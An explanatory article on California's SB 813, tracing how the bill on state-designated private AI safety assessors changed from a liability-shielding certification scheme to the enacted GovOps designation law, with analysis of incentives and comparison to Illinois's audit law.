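# California SB 813: state oversight of private organizations that assess AI safety

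## Where the bill came from and how it became law

Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) is a California law about the private organizations that assess the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) until 1 January 2028 to work out how it will recognize outside experts in AI risk. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) explicitly states that no developer has to hire one of these experts.

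Earlier versions of SB 813 would have done much more than the enacted law. Versions from March 2025 would have had the state Attorney General approve private regulators, whose certificates would have protected AI developers in court. Versions from January 2026 until late August would have created a state AI commission. The enacted law contains neither provision, but summaries of SB 813 often mix the versions. Even the Senate staff's floor analysis of 30 August 2026, the day of the final votes, still includes cost estimates for the court protection and the commission.

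The bill's author is State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton. Its sponsor (in the California legislature, the outside group that proposes or promotes a bill) was Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and accepts no donations from corporations, including AI laboratories, according to the web page of its *Open Letter* on the bill. But legislative staff wrote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that Fathom itself hoped to become one of the approved regulators, and that it thought only a handful of organizations, including Fathom, would qualify.

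McNerney's 2025 text had the Attorney General approve private bodies, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), to certify AI models and applications. Since January 2026 they have been called "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The state's approval of such a body is called *designation*, and the body's finding that an AI model or application meets the body's requirements is called *certification*. The enacted law keeps designation but not certification. It defines an IVO as an AI auditor that GovOps has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. An AI auditor is a person or organization that audits, on behalf of a third party, the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law.

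### The veto of SB 1047 and the governor's working group

California had tried a more direct approach the year before. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required companies that train the largest AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities and put safeguards in place, and set up a state body to oversee the companies. TIME reported that in August 2024 the professors Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell urged lawmakers to pass it as the "bare minimum for effective regulation." The Legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it in September.

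In his message vetoing SB 1047, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* quotes in part, Newsom accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading, and he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself." He then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for a report on how California should govern AI.

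The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models ("frontier" meaning the most advanced) released a draft report in March 2025. It recommended more transparency and supported third-party assessment of AI systems. Senator Jerry McNerney unveiled SB 813 a week later, and his office's *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence* cites the draft's findings. On the day Newsom signed the law, McNerney went further, saying in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that it codified one of the group's primary recommendations. The law does move in the direction the group recommended, but his claim seems to overstate how far it goes. It gives the state a way to recognize competent outside assessors, but each developer decides whether to let them assess its systems.

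Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee saw the 2025 bill SB 813 as nearly the opposite of SB 1047. They said SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard for AI governance, while SB 813 outsourced the government's oversight and set a maximum, because a developer had only to do enough to keep its certificate.

### Private regulators with public approval

The idea of licensing private regulators is older than the bill. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of government and computer science at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed it for AI in *Regulatory Markets*. They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the specialized knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, while an industry that regulates itself is not accountable to the public. Under their proposal, the government would decide what outcomes it wants, license private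 regulators that can deliver them, and require companies to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find the best methods.

Fathom names this paper as an inspiration in its response to the working group's draft. Its plan differs in one major way, because Hadfield and Clark would make the purchase compulsory, while Fathom would let developers stay out altogether. A voluntary scheme has to give developers a reason to join. Fathom proposed that certification give them an affirmative defense against negligence claims. An affirmative defense is a fact that, once the defendant proves it, defeats the claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true.

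In the response, Fathom also explains why it wanted a state law when it was hoping for national standards. Every state has negligence law, under which courts judge defendants by a "standard of care," meaning the conduct expected of a reasonable person or company in the same position. Fathom reasoned that if MROs defined that standard for AI developers in California, courts elsewhere would tend to follow, and other states could recognize the same MROs. Developers who found one MRO's requirements too burdensome could move to a competitor. Fathom saw this as an advantage because it would push MROs to find ways of complying that did not slow innovation.

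The hope for a single standard was still largely unmet by mid-2026. Ohio had its own IVO proposal, and Connecticut had a pilot program. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained in a letter reproduced by CalMatters that the states were working from different assumptions.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, gave a fuller version of the argument in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that nobody can yet list the right rules for advanced AI, so the urgent task is to design a process that can produce and revise them. He thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. In his scheme, the government authorizes as many private bodies as it sees fit, and developers may opt in to oversight by one of them. The body checks that the developer meets a heightened standard of care, and in return the developer gets protection from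 tort liability (civil suits over injury or damage) when customers misuse its models. Ball takes no position on which approach to governance is best, so he wants several bodies to try different approaches in competition with one another.

SB 813 resembles Ball's scheme but differs in two ways. First, the bill had MROs certify particular models and applications, whereas Ball would oversee companies. Ball considers models too unstable to regulate, since developers update them almost weekly and legal thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared failed to capture those models. Second, the bill covered AI of every kind, while Ball was concerned with the few firms at the frontier.

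Ball's influence on the bill is harder to judge. His paper lists him as a fellow of Fathom and thanks three people there. When SB 813 was launched, McNerney's office quoted his praise for it but identified him only as a research fellow at George Mason University. However, the paper came out in April 2025, after McNerney had published the MRO text, so the drafters cannot have worked from the published version.

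### The open letter

That same month, Fathom (2025) published a letter to California's lawmakers from 21 scholars and researchers. The letter was dated 17 April, and Fathom announced it on 21 April in *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California*. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig, the four professors who had called SB 1047 a bare minimum, signed the letter and were now backing a much lighter bill. Hadfield also signed. According to *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, a newsletter report by Decoded, the year's narrower proposals were also winning over people who had opposed the earlier, broader one.

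The signers argued that AI is hard for traditional government agencies to regulate because it changes so quickly that nobody can foresee what it will be able to do, or when. They said guardrails were still necessary, so independent experts should write the safety standards and revise them as the technology changes, while remaining accountable to the state. When McNerney launched the bill, he similarly said that outside experts could adapt more nimbly than the Legislature.

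The Judiciary Committee's staff shared the letter's premise but drew a different conclusion. They wrote that if AI systems keep changing, no certification process can anticipate all the risks, and developers should stay answerable in court for carelessness. The letter barely addresses that objection, mentioning only "certain legal protections" for those who opt in. It also concerns the March 2025 text of the bill, so it doesn't show what its signers think of the law that Newsom signed.

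### Eighteen months in the Legislature

SB 813 began as a bill about occupational therapists' paperwork. McNerney replaced the whole text on 26 March 2025, and his office announced it as a new bill. The dates and votes below come from LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) and CalMatters. In the table, a "rebuttable presumption" is a conclusion that a court must draw unless contrary evidence overcomes it.

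| Date | Step | Vote | What the new text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Feb 2025 | McNerney introduces the bill | | Occupational therapists would keep client records for 10 years instead of 7 |
| 26 Mar 2025 | Rewrite | | Substitutes MROs, which the Attorney General designates; makes certification an affirmative defense |
| 29 Apr 2025 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 10-0 | |
| 1 May 2025 | Amendment | | Reduces the defense to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care; tells the Attorney General to write regulations |
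| 12 May 2025 | Senate Appropriations Committee moves the bill to its suspense file | 7-0 | |
| 23 May 2025 | Senate Appropriations Committee holds the bill | | |
| 5 Jan 2026 | Rewrite | | Puts a state commission in the Attorney General's place; renames MROs as IVOs; removes the court protection |
| 22 Jan 2026 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5-2 | |
| 27 Jan 2026 | Senate floor | 31-7 | |
| 16 Jun 2026 | Rewrite | | Has the commission write two tiers of standards for AI audits; drops certification by IVOs |
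| 1 Jul 2026 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 11-2 | |
| 2 Jul 2026 | Amendment | | Gives the Legislature two of the commission's seven appointments; makes an audit relevant, but not conclusive, in court |
| 13 Aug 2026 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11-3 | |
| 13 Aug 2026 | Amendment | | Drops the condition that AB 1405, on a registry of AI auditors, must also become law |
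| 24 Aug 2026 | Rewrite | | Removes the commission and its standards; gives GovOps the task of choosing IVOs |
| 26 Aug 2026 | Amendment | | Lets IVOs charge the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result |
| 30 Aug 2026 | Assembly floor | 67-6 | |
| 30 Aug 2026 | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes | 39-0 | |
| 9 Sep 2026 | Newsom signs | | |

Appropriations committees use the suspense file to set costly bills aside and decide on them together. In May 2025 the Senate committee's staff could not estimate what it would cost the Department of Justice to designate MROs, or the courts to handle the presumption. The committee held the bill, which stopped it for the year. Because California's Legislature works in two-year sessions, McNerney was able to take up the same bill the following January with a different text.

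By the summer of 2026 the case for the bill had shifted towards auditing. Legislators had proposed independent audits in several AI bills but enacted none of them. SB 53, the 2025 law that makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, both lost their audit requirements before they passed. In their July analysis, staff of the Assembly privacy committee quoted a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups had complained that AI auditors lacked common standards, credentials and professional discipline. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what rules, and that SB 813 would help to build one. They may have read the trade groups too charitably, since TechNet also opposed SB 813 and the Chamber opposed it unless McNerney amended it.

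By then McNerney had begun working with the privacy committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose AB 1405 proposed a state registry of AI auditors. From June, his bill was to take effect only if hers became law. An amendment of 13 August dropped that condition, eleven days before the rewrite that removed the commission.

On 24 August the Assembly voted 54-18 to suspend one of its own rules and withdrew the bill from the Rules Committee. Both houses passed the bill on 30 August. LegiScan lists the Senate's final vote as 39-0, while the bill's official history lists it as 37-0. Some news reports give other early counts.

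Seven senators had voted against the commission bill in January, but none voted against the final text. Organized opposition had also shrunk. In April 2025 the opponents ranged from the Chamber of Commerce to the Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group. On 30 August 2026 Senate staff listed one verified opponent, the Business Software Alliance, and three supporters: Fathom, the AI safety group Encode, and Anthropic.

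## How private certifiers would be approved, supervised and removed

The 2025 versions of SB 813 set out how a private body would become an MRO, what it would have to do each year, and how it could lose its status. CalMatters reproduces the March and May texts, which differ on only a few of these points.

Suppose a nonprofit called Tamarack wants to certify AI models for hospitals, and a company called Larkfield has built one, Osprey, that reads patients' records and suggests treatments to doctors.

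### Applying to become an MRO

Almost any organization could have applied. The bill defined an MRO as an entity that the Attorney General had designated as an MRO and that performed an MRO's functions. Legislative staff pointed out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) that this definition was circular, but the May text kept it. The flaw matters less because the Attorney General would screen applicants mainly by reading their plans.

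Tamarack's plan would need every part in the left-hand column below. The answers on the right are invented.

| Required part of the plan | What Tamarack might write |
|---|---|
| Audits of whether the developer took "heightened care" and followed best practices, before and after deployment | Test the model on 5,000 past cases before release, then review a sample of its suggestions every month |
| An approach to named high-impact risks: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; malign persuasion; and model autonomy and exfiltration (the unauthorized copying of a model out of its developer's systems) | Test whether outsiders can break into the model or copy it, and whether it gives help with weapons |
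| Disclosure by the developer of risks, incidents and efforts to reduce risk | Developers report any dangerous suggestion within 72 hours |
| The scope and duration of a certificate, with technical thresholds for updates that require a new one | A certificate lasts one year; any update that adds a new task requires recertification |
| Data for public reports, with protection for trade secrets and against antitrust problems | Publish combined error rates without naming developers |
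| Any use of security vendors (outside firms that test a model's safety and security), and how to train and certify them | Use two trained firms for break-in tests |
| Protection for whistleblowers at certified developers | A confidential hotline and a ban on retaliation |
| Remedies when a developer stops complying | 30 days to fix the problem, then decertification |
| Reporting of wider risks and benefits to society, and contact with federal and other states' authorities | A yearly public summary and a named liaison officer |

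An applicant could tailor its plan to one segment of the market, but the plan still had to cover every risk on the list. Tamarack would have had to explain its approach to nuclear threats even if it wanted to certify only hospital software. (The January 2026 rewrite replaced the fixed list with risks specific to each body's expertise.) The committee's staff also noticed that once the Attorney General had designated Tamarack based on a hospital plan, nothing in the bill would have stopped it from certifying self-driving cars.

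The bill left almost all the numbers to the applicant. For example, Tamarack rather than the state would decide how large an update had to be before Osprey needed a new certificate. The scheme was designed to leave such details to private bodies, but Hadfield and Clark still wanted the government to set the outcomes. The 2025 bill asked only for "acceptable mitigation of risk", which it did not define.

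### The Attorney General's decision

To decide whether Tamarack's plan met that standard, the Attorney General would consider four factors:

- the qualifications of its staff;
- the quality of the plan, including the rigor of its testing methods and whether it would produce measurable standards;
- its independence from the AI industry;
- whether it served a particular segment of that industry.

Business and consumer groups both found these criteria too vague, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted objective tests to replace phrases such as "viability and rigor", and asked what counted as "heightened care" or "significant harm". A coalition of three advocacy groups (the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity) said the Legislature should give much clearer directions before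 delegating such decisions to private bodies. The committee's staff added that the bill set no threshold for independence. If a former Larkfield executive sat on Tamarack's board, or a tenth of Tamarack's budget came from an AI company, the Attorney General would have had no rule for deciding whether Tamarack was independent enough.

The two camps wanted greater clarity for different reasons. The Chamber and TechNet feared that MROs would exclude industry and lose its practical knowledge, while the advocacy groups feared that industry would get too close to the MROs.

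The bill also required the Attorney General to designate at least one MRO and barred the office from modifying an applicant's plan. The coalition read the first rule as a duty to designate someone even if no applicant was good enough. If Tamarack had been the only applicant, and its plan had been sound except for a weak rule on reporting incidents, the Attorney General could not have rewritten that rule and would have had difficulty turning Tamarack down.

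A May 2025 amendment partly addressed this problem by directing the Attorney General to write regulations, with input from stakeholders, that set minimum requirements for plans. The office could then have announced in advance what an incident rule must contain. The bill still required the Attorney General to designate at least one body.

The Chamber also objected that the approving agency should have technical knowledge, which the Attorney General's office lacked. The staff reported that several groups doubted whether the office had the resources or technical sophistication to judge the plans. In response, the May text allowed the Attorney General to charge applicants and MROs fees to cover the office's reasonable costs. The fees could have paid for engineers, though the amendment did not require the office to hire any. If only a few bodies applied, each fee would have had to be large to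 support a competent team.

Fathom hoped to become an MRO itself, which made the choice more awkward. The coalition said it was unclear whether any organization in the United States could meet the requirements "other than perhaps the sponsor of this legislation". Nothing in the bill reserved a place for Fathom, and it seems to have been open with the staff about its hopes. But Fathom was promoting rules under which it expected to earn a designation, and the Attorney General could not refuse every applicant. TechNet preferred to build on established bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, rather than create new ones. It said California's Air Resources Board and Department of Motor Vehicles had already worked successfully that way.

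### Certifying a model and its updates

Suppose the Attorney General designates Tamarack, and Larkfield then chooses to seek a certificate for Osprey. The March text was unclear about what Tamarack would certify. Its section on an MRO's duties required the MRO to certify that *developers* exercised heightened care, but its section on court protection referred to certified *models and applications*. The May text specified models and applications, so Tamarack would test Osprey and certify it if it met Tamarack's own requirements.

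Eight months later, Larkfield releases an update that lets Osprey write prescriptions as well as suggest treatments. Writing prescriptions is a new task, so under Tamarack's plan the updated model needs a new certificate. Tamarack tests the model and finds that it overlooks some dangerous drug combinations. It tells Larkfield to fix the fault within 30 days. If Larkfield does not, Tamarack has to decertify the model, because the bill required an MRO to decertify any model that failed its requirements.

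The weak point in this sequence is that Tamarack has to find out about the update. The 2025 bill required plans to ensure that developers disclosed risks, incidents and their efforts to reduce risk, but it did not mention updates. The January 2026 version added to these disclosures any changes in risk caused by modifying a model after certification. Ball's complaint that developers update their models almost weekly also applies here. If minor updates triggered recertification, Tamarack would be recertifying Osprey all the time, but if only major ones did, the certificate would gradually come to describe a version that no hospital was using.

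Tamarack would also have to send an annual report to the Legislature and the Attorney General. It would cover what AI models could do, the risks and benefits to society, and whether existing tests and safeguards were adequate. It would also list the certificates issued, the combined results of the assessments, and any remedies Tamarack had ordered, including whether developers had complied. Larkfield's response to the drug-combination fault would be included. Tamarack would have to keep documents related to its work for ten years, which could help if a slow-developing injury led to a lawsuit.

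To show that it was still independent, Tamarack would audit its board's composition, its funding sources, whether it had the resources to carry out its plan, and whether civil society took part in its evaluations and reports. It would do this every year and report the findings to the Attorney General. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff objected that the MRO would be auditing itself. They also found no provision for how the Attorney General would monitor an MRO other than by reading this audit and the annual report. The objection seems right, because if Tamarack came to depend on Larkfield's money, the state would rely mainly on Tamarack to report it.

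### How an MRO could lose its designation

A designation lasted three years, after which the body could apply again. During that time the Attorney General could revoke it, but did not have to, on any of five grounds:

- The MRO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The MRO systematically failed to follow its plan.
- A material change compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Changes in technology had made its methods obsolete.
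- A model or application that it had certified caused a significant harm.

The advocacy coalition complained that the words "materially", "systematically" and "significant" restricted the Attorney General too much. Tamarack could occasionally depart from its plan, or certify models that did repeated but smaller harm, and keep its designation. The first two qualifiers seem reasonable, since few people would want the state to shut down a certifier over a clerical error. "Significant harm" is harder to defend because the bill did not define it or require the MRO to be at fault. The Attorney General could probably revoke Tamarack's designation if Osprey killed one patient through a drug reaction that no test could have revealed, but it is unclear whether giving ten thousand patients a mild rash would be grounds for revocation.

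Revocation was also the only penalty in the bill, as the staff noted, regardless of how serious the misconduct was. The Attorney General could not fine an MRO or suspend it for a few months. If California had only two or three MROs, removing one would have disrupted every developer that relied on it, so the Attorney General would probably have hesitated to do so.

Neither 2025 text covers what happens to existing certificates when an MRO loses its designation. This is a serious omission because a developer's protection in court depended on whether an MRO had certified the model "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries". Suppose the Attorney General revokes Tamarack's designation in June and Osprey injures a patient in July. The patient's lawyer could argue that Tamarack is no longer an MRO, so Osprey no longer has an MRO's certificate. Larkfield's lawyer could reply that Tamarack was an MRO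 when it issued the certificate, which nobody has withdrawn.

The coalition feared something close to the second reading, warning that a developer would keep its protection even after the Attorney General had taken steps to remove the MRO's designation. The bill gave the Attorney General no express power to decertify a model directly, and it did not say who would take over a former MRO's certificates. The same question would have come up whenever a three-year term ended without renewal. The Attorney General's general power to adopt regulations under the May text might have been enough to settle it.

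### Who pays the certifier

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought the scheme could produce a "race to the bottom". MROs would compete for developers' business, and the easiest way to attract developers would be to ask less of them. If Tamarack insisted on monthly reviews and a rival MRO did not, Larkfield could go to the rival. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the legal research institute LawAI, makes a similar criticism of later IVO schemes, including a Connecticut pilot with up to five IVOs. Developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them, which would give those bodies a financial reason to keep standards low.

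The Legislature's findings in the 2025 bill predicted the reverse, a "race to the top" in which a respected certificate would help a company win customers. The outcome depends largely on whether customers can tell a strict certificate from a lenient one. A hospital might be able to, because its doctors can check Osprey's advice, but someone using a chatbot at home probably could not. With only a handful of MROs, there might be too little competition to lower standards, but there would also be little pressure to improve them.

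The May amendments only partly answered this objection. They told the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules requiring MROs to report on their directors and donors and disclose their income from certification. The public would have seen how much of Tamarack's money came from Larkfield, but Larkfield would still have been paying. An explicit ban on fees that depend on the result of an assessment came only in August 2026.

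In an argument that Senate staff quoted in January 2026, Fathom defended IVOs by comparing them to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules; the cybersecurity frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and LEED, a rating system for green buildings. FASB and NIST are weak comparisons because FASB does not check whether companies follow its rules and NIST is a federal agency. LEED is closer because building owners pay for its certificates. But Fathom gave no evidence in that argument that competition for clients had kept standards high in any of the three cases.

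*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of Hadfield and Clark's proposal to study the payment problem. Each private regulator in the model first decides whether to invest in good testing. A diligent regulator spends 1 unit and has a 60% chance, in the main examples, of catching an unsafe company, while a lax one spends nothing and catches nobody. AI companies see which kind of regulator they have and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. A company that skips safety work gets to market faster but risks a disaster, and a regulator that catches it slows it down. Over time, regulators and companies copy peers that earn more.

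The important cases are those in which society would be better off if companies were careful, but they would not be careful on their own. Companies then act safely under a diligent regulator but not under a lax one. The table applies the paper's formulas to these cases, with a government payment of 1.2 per company.

| How the government pays regulators | Diligent regulator earns | Lax regulator earns |
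|---|---|---|
| A flat payment for each company overseen | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A "bounty" for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| A "vigilant" payment, which the government takes back if the regulator misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

The flat payment rewards laziness. The bounty leaves a diligent regulator even worse off, though it looks more efficient because the government pays only for results. Companies behave well when they know a diligent regulator is watching, so that regulator catches nobody and earns nothing to cover its costs. In the long run, regulators stop investing and companies stay unsafe. Only the vigilant payment makes diligence profitable, provided it is larger than the extra cost of good testing.

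Even then, Bova and colleagues found that some regulators remained lax. Once companies have become safe out of habit, a regulator can relax without losing its payment, and unsafe behavior can return. Raising the payment brings in more diligent regulators, but in the model it can also lead them to slow companies down when the risks are too small to justify it.

The results depend on assumptions that SB 813 did not meet. Companies in the model have to use a regulator, whereas Larkfield could have operated without an MRO. The government in the model pays the regulators, but under the May text MROs could have paid fees to the state while earning their income from developers. The paper does not model collusion, or regulators that come to serve the companies they oversee. According to the paper, companies that set their own payments would probably pay more to regulators they thought would be lenient,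 though some might pay extra for a prestigious one.

The rule on significant harm was the closest thing in SB 813 to a vigilant payment. Tamarack would keep its designation, and the income that came with it, unless a model it had certified seriously harmed someone. That rule would take effect only after the injury, whereas in the theoretical model the government can take the payment back as soon as it learns that a regulator has missed unsafe conduct. To learn this, the government has to monitor AI companies itself, and the 2025 bill did not give the Attorney General that task.

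## What a developer would gain from certification

Certification was voluntary, so the 2025 bill offered developers that sought it some protection from lawsuits. The enacted law instead has a modest rule about evidence.

### One accident under four rules

California law makes people and companies responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. A person who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury.

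Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee gave an example of how the March 2025 bill would have changed this. A developer gets a certificate for an application that drives cars and sells the application to a company with a fleet of vehicles. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on public streets anyway, and one kills a pedestrian.

The table shows what would happen under each version of the bill if the pedestrian's family sued both companies. In the last row, the developer has had an audit instead of being certified, because IVOs no longer issued certificates in that version.

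| Version | Rule | Suing the developer | Suing the fleet owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is an affirmative defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct | The developer wins by proving that the application had a certificate when the pedestrian died, unless the family proves intentional misconduct | The same defense applies, even though the owner knew about the problems |
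| May 2025 | Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care | The family must bring evidence against the presumption and prove carelessness | The certificate creates no presumption for the owner; the family must prove carelessness and can point to the problems the owner ignored |
| January 2026 | None | The family must prove carelessness; the developer can offer its certificate as evidence of care | As in May 2025 |
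| July 2026 and the enacted law | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | The family must prove carelessness; either side can cite the audit | The owner can cite the audit too, but must still answer for the problems it ignored |

The March text did not limit who could use the defense. The Judiciary Committee's staff concluded the defense would give "near total immunity" to the developer, the company that deployed the application and even the end user. They considered intentional misconduct "an extremely high bar". The family could have argued that the fleet owner acted intentionally when it sent out cars it knew to be unsafe, but a court might have decided the owner was merely reckless because it never meant to hurt anyone.

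The staff thought the Attorney General, who had approved the MRO, might be the only party left for the family to sue. That suit would probably have failed too, because California law generally protects public agencies from liability for the licenses and approvals they grant.

### What the presumption was worth

The May 2025 amendment protected only developers, and it protected them much less. Under the text reproduced by CalMatters, a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". How much evidence that would take depends on which of two kinds of presumption the bill created. California's Evidence Code distinguishes them by their effect:

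- **Burden of producing evidence:** the jury must accept the presumed fact until the other side introduces evidence that could support the opposite conclusion. The presumption then disappears, and the jury weighs the evidence as usual.
- **Burden of proof:** the jury must accept the presumed fact unless the other side proves that it is false.

The bill did not specify which kind of presumption it created, but its wording better fits one that affects the burden of producing evidence. Suppose an engineer testifies that the developer never tested the driving application at night. If the judge finds that this testimony contradicts the presumption, the jury no longer has to assume from the certificate that the developer was careful. The family then has to convince the jury that the developer was careless, as in any negligence case.

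Either kind of presumption would have helped developers less than it seems, because the Evidence Code already requires a person who accuses someone of carelessness to prove it. The family would have needed evidence against the developer even if the developer had no certificate. The presumption might have mattered most when the family knew little about how the developer worked and had to rely on the accident itself as a sign of carelessness.

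The presumption also applied only to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. In California, people injured by a defective product can sue its maker without proving carelessness. If a court had treated the driving application as a product, the presumption would not have defeated such a claim, but the March defense would have.

Staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee expected the presumption to create more work for the courts, at a cost of about $10,500 per eight-hour court day. They warned that it might encourage people to bring claims they otherwise would not have brought, but did not explain why a rule that favored defendants would do so. They also warned that it could make trials more complex, which is easier to understand because the two sides would have had a new issue to argue about.

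### Arguments over the shield

The strict March defense drew most of the criticism, but it was meant to bring developers into the scheme. The Legislature's findings in the 2025 text, as CalMatters reproduces them, added that lower litigation risk would encourage investment and that MROs would make compliance more predictable. Predictability is valuable to developers because an MRO could tell them in advance what a reasonable developer would do, whereas a jury in a negligence case may decide this years after the event.

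The public could also have benefited, because a demanding MRO might have prevented accidents that a court could only compensate people for afterwards. The bill directed MROs to ensure "heightened care", which seems stricter than the ordinary care that negligence law requires.

A developer that actually took heightened care would usually have won a negligence suit even without the defense, which would mainly have saved it the cost and uncertainty of a trial. The defense would have changed the outcome mostly when a careless developer had obtained a certificate. The harm from the defense would therefore have depended largely on how often MROs certified models they should have rejected.

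The Judiciary Committee's staff thought the shield would also make developers less careful. The risk of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to test their products thoroughly and to keep looking for new dangers. The staff predicted that certified developers would take a "check-the-box" approach to safety and do only what their certificates required. They thought companies that deployed certified models would have a reason not to look for dangers at all. The less a company knew, the harder it would be to prove intentional misconduct, so the fleet owner in the example would have been safer in court if it had never checked the cars.

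This argument is stronger for deployers than for developers. A developer that stopped looking for faults could, but only if the MRO noticed, have been decertified and lost its protection.

The staff also worried about how the shield would interact with other laws. SB 243, then a pending bill on companion chatbots, would have let injured users and their families sue. If a certified chatbot application encouraged someone to commit suicide, the SB 813 defense could have blocked the family's claim.

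The coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED) gave a more extreme example, quoted in the committee's analysis, in which an armed AI drone accidentally brings down a passenger plane. If an MRO had certified the drone's AI system, the system's developer would not have been liable unless the developer meant to shoot down the plane, even if it had recklessly cut corners to keep up with competitors. The coalition also listed harms such as disinformation and discrimination, but the shield would not have applied to many of these because it covered only claims for personal injury and property damage. The coalition said the best option was to require AI developers to accept regulation, as makers of other potentially dangerous products must.

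The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already reward good behavior, because judges and juries routinely consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. A developer that complied with an MRO's standards could use that to show it had been careful, provided the standards were good. The group said injured people should not lose their claims because of poor standards.

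This objection seems the most persuasive, because accepting it would give MROs a useful role without making victims bear the losses from MROs' mistakes. But it would not solve the problem of attracting developers, who would have to pay for certification without knowing how much weight a jury would give it.

### What the enacted law offers instead

The enacted rule is close to what the Consumer Attorneys described in 2025. McNerney added it in July 2026 as one of several changes agreed with the Assembly privacy committee. Under the final wording in CalMatters, an audit is relevant if the auditor followed "a standard identified under this chapter".

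The rule makes it harder for a judge to exclude such an audit as irrelevant, but many judges would probably have admitted a good audit anyway. The rule covers both developers and deployers, in lawsuits over any kind of harm. The auditor need not be an IVO, so a developer might get the same benefit from an auditor that the state has not designated. A separate provision prevents anyone from being liable *solely* for failing to meet a standard under the law.

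Under the same rule, the pedestrian's family could use an audit against the developer if it had warned that the driving application braked too late at night. The developers that most need an audit, those that expect a bad result, therefore have a reason to avoid one.

TechNet complained in January 2026 that the bill "lacks clear incentives and sufficient guardrails", according to the Senate floor analysis. The complaint was fair, but losing the liability shield cannot have been TechNet's main objection, because it had also opposed the 2025 bill, which offered that shield as a clear incentive. In the same analysis, Fathom praised the bill for "legal risk mitigation", although the version analyzed contained no rule about liability.

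One possible incentive is trust, which the Judiciary Committee's staff suggested in 2025 might be enough on its own, since a certificate could reassure deployers, consumers and government purchasing officers. This would work best with large customers, because a hospital or fleet owner could refuse to buy a model that no IVO had assessed, while most consumers would not know what an IVO was. Developers may also find it harder to advertise an assessment because GovOps has to post a notice that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system.

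Government purchasing could be a stronger incentive, because a state agency can put conditions in its contracts. The January 2026 bill would have directed the commission to recommend such conditions for AI. The enacted law has no provision on purchasing, so any agency that wants IVO assessments will have to ask for them on its own initiative.

The strongest incentive to seek certification would be another law that required audits. According to the Assembly privacy committee's staff, California had no such law in July 2026, but two pending bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would require annual audits of companion chatbots.

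### Where audits are becoming compulsory

Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act made Illinois the first state to require independent annual audits of large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the main terms. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits become compulsory a year later. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

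According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the Illinois audits test whether companies follow their own published plans for managing catastrophic risks. Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, and their reports must describe any significant departures from the law's requirements. State officials can read the reports, while the public gets a summary. A company with an undemanding plan could presumably pass fairly easily. Under California's 2025 bill, the MROs would have set their own requirements.

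Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 could complement each other. SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but California trade groups had complained that there were hardly any for AI. If GovOps chooses IVOs well, a developer that needs an auditor for Illinois could start with California's list. SB 813 also directs GovOps to let companies reuse audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable, so one audit might serve in both states.

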